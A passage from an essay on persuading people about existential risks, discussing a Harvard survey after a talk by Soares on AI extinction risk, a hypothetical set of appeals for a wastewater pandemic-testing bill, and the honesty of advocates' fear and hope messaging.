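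About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody seriously interfered with the companies developing it. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more.

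| Earlier knowledge of the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers than anyone else. A good discussion may have helped them understand an unfamiliar subject, or they may have been easier to persuade because they didn't yet know the counterarguments. The experts' results don't show which explanation is right, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

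The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. Afterwards, 96% agreed. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Although the audience answered anonymously, they may have felt some pressure to raise their estimates after listening to him.

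The survey had no control group. Little besides the event could have changed people's views in an hour, but the survey can't separate the effect of Soares's argument from that of Kestin's questions or the wish to agree with a speaker. It also measured beliefs only that evening, so it doesn't show whether anyone who left convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone later acted on that belief, for example by contacting a politician.

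Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random, but nobody in their experiments read about both AI's dangers and its benefits. The results therefore don't show whether mentioning the benefits makes a warning more or less effective.

### One appeal in four versions

An imaginary campaign shows what a better test could look like. Suppose the US Congress is about to vote on a national network that tests wastewater for new viruses. A campaign group wants people to write to their representatives, and drafts four versions of an appeal:

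1. Threat only: "Covid-19 killed millions of people. The next pandemic could be worse, especially if someone releases a virus made in a laboratory. It could kill you and people you love."
2. Vast future only: "Far more people could live after us than have ever lived, and their lives could be much better than ours. If a pandemic killed everyone, none of them would be born."
3. Threat with an action: the first version, followed by "Testing wastewater can reveal a new virus early. Congress votes this month on paying for it nationwide. Please write to your representative today and ask for a yes vote."
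4. Threat with an action and a modest picture of success: the third version, followed by "If the bill passes, doctors could hear about an outbreak sooner and have more time to contain it. It won't stop every pandemic, but it would give us a better chance."

The predictions below are inferences from research on other messages, mostly about health and climate change. They are not results for these four texts.

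| Version | Predicted effect | Reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only | More worry and sharing, few letters | The gloomy climate message made people more willing to share information but had no clear overall effect on policy support |
| Vast future only | More people see extinction as uniquely bad, few letters | A reminder of the long future changed judgements, but a thought experiment about future people did not change which career resources people chose |
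| Threat with an action | Many more letters | Fear appeals work better when they include an effective action, especially one that people only have to take once |
| Threat, action and modest success | About as many letters as the third version, perhaps slightly more | Messages that society can solve a problem have had almost no effect on average, but this one says what the action would achieve |

The third prediction is the safest because the first two versions don't mention the vote, so few of their readers would think of writing a letter. The fourth is much less certain because its last sentences might persuade doubtful readers that the network would work, or they might make the appeal longer without adding much. Leaving out the warning that the network won't stop every pandemic would make the ending more cheerful, but also more like the reassurance that reduced motivation in other experiments.

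The comparison is unfair to the argument from the size of the future, because the second version doesn't ask readers to do anything. A fifth version should combine the vast future with the same request to write to Congress. If it produced as many letters as the third, the future would be as good a reason to write as the threat, and the request would account for most of the third version's effect. A sixth could add a sentence about future generations to the third version, to test whether it strengthens an appeal that already works. Such a sentence might at least do little harm, judging by how people rated pandemic preparedness in Rethink Priorities' tests.

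A campaign would need to test the better versions on large groups to find out which works best. If 2% of people who read the third version wrote a letter and 3% of those who read the fourth did, researchers would need about 3,800 readers of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should count the letters people send rather than ask readers whether they intend to write, which would be easier but less reliable.

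### How much fear and hope the evidence allows

When Schubert and colleagues presented a utopian future as fact, many more people found extinction uniquely bad than when they were simply reminded that humanity could have a long future. The texts differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that advocates may gain support dishonestly, by promising more than they know.

Exaggerating a danger can be just as tempting. A campaigner could truthfully write that half of a Harvard audience put the risk from AI at 60% or more after hearing the evidence, and still mislead readers. The audience had chosen to come, and the question covered permanent loss of power as well as extinction and assumed that nobody would seriously interfere with the companies. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question without that assumption was 5% and the average was 16.2%. An honest campaigner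 would mention both groups, or at least not present the Harvard figure as what experts believe.

This doesn't mean Yudkowsky and Soares must quote 5%. If they are convinced that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a softer title would misrepresent their view. But readers also need to know that many people who work on AI disagree. The same applies to Amodei's forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his company would profit if people believed it.

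A warning can admit uncertainty and still be strong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledges that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the risks may never happen. He still wants people to plan as well as they can, because nobody can predict the future with certainty. Similarly, the appeal about wastewater says that a pandemic "could" be worse than Covid-19 and that testing would give people "a better chance". A sceptical reader would find both claims defensible, and neither depends on knowing the exact risk.

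### The public, officials and committed workers

The appeal to write to Congress suits members of the public, most of whom have only a few minutes for the subject. They don't need to accept a theory about future generations to want earlier warning of a new virus. Advocates can mention those generations as a further reason and offer a longer explanation to anyone who becomes interested.

Officials need to know what a measure would require, what it would cost and whom it would affect. A cost-benefit case can help those who have to justify spending. Amodei advises governments to keep rules simple and impose no more burden than necessary, partly because the rules will bind people who doubt the danger and may turn out to be right. Officials can turn a request for outside evaluators into a draft rule, which they can't do with a vision of abundance. But the reactions in Washington and Beijing suggest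 that advocates also have to explain how a measure would work if a rival country refused to join.

The messenger can matter as much as the wording. Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay was aimed at people who know the basics, have not thought much about the danger, and are willing to listen because of who wrote it. Amodei's position makes Karpf suspicious of him, but it may make an official or investor take him seriously. A campaign group could ask a public health doctor to explain the wastewater bill to voters and an AI executive to explain safety testing to ministers, as long as it disclosed what each stood to gain.

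People who already work on existential risk have less to learn from another warning. At Harvard, those who knew a great deal about the subject raised their estimates by only 3 points on average. Arguments that help them choose between projects are more useful to them. A researcher can see from the size of the future why a refuge might be worth building, and from Forethought's argument why it matters who would govern the survivors. She can't work out from either how many hours to work, and a manager who cites 10¹⁶ lives when asking her to work another weekend is more likely to make her quit than to save those lives.
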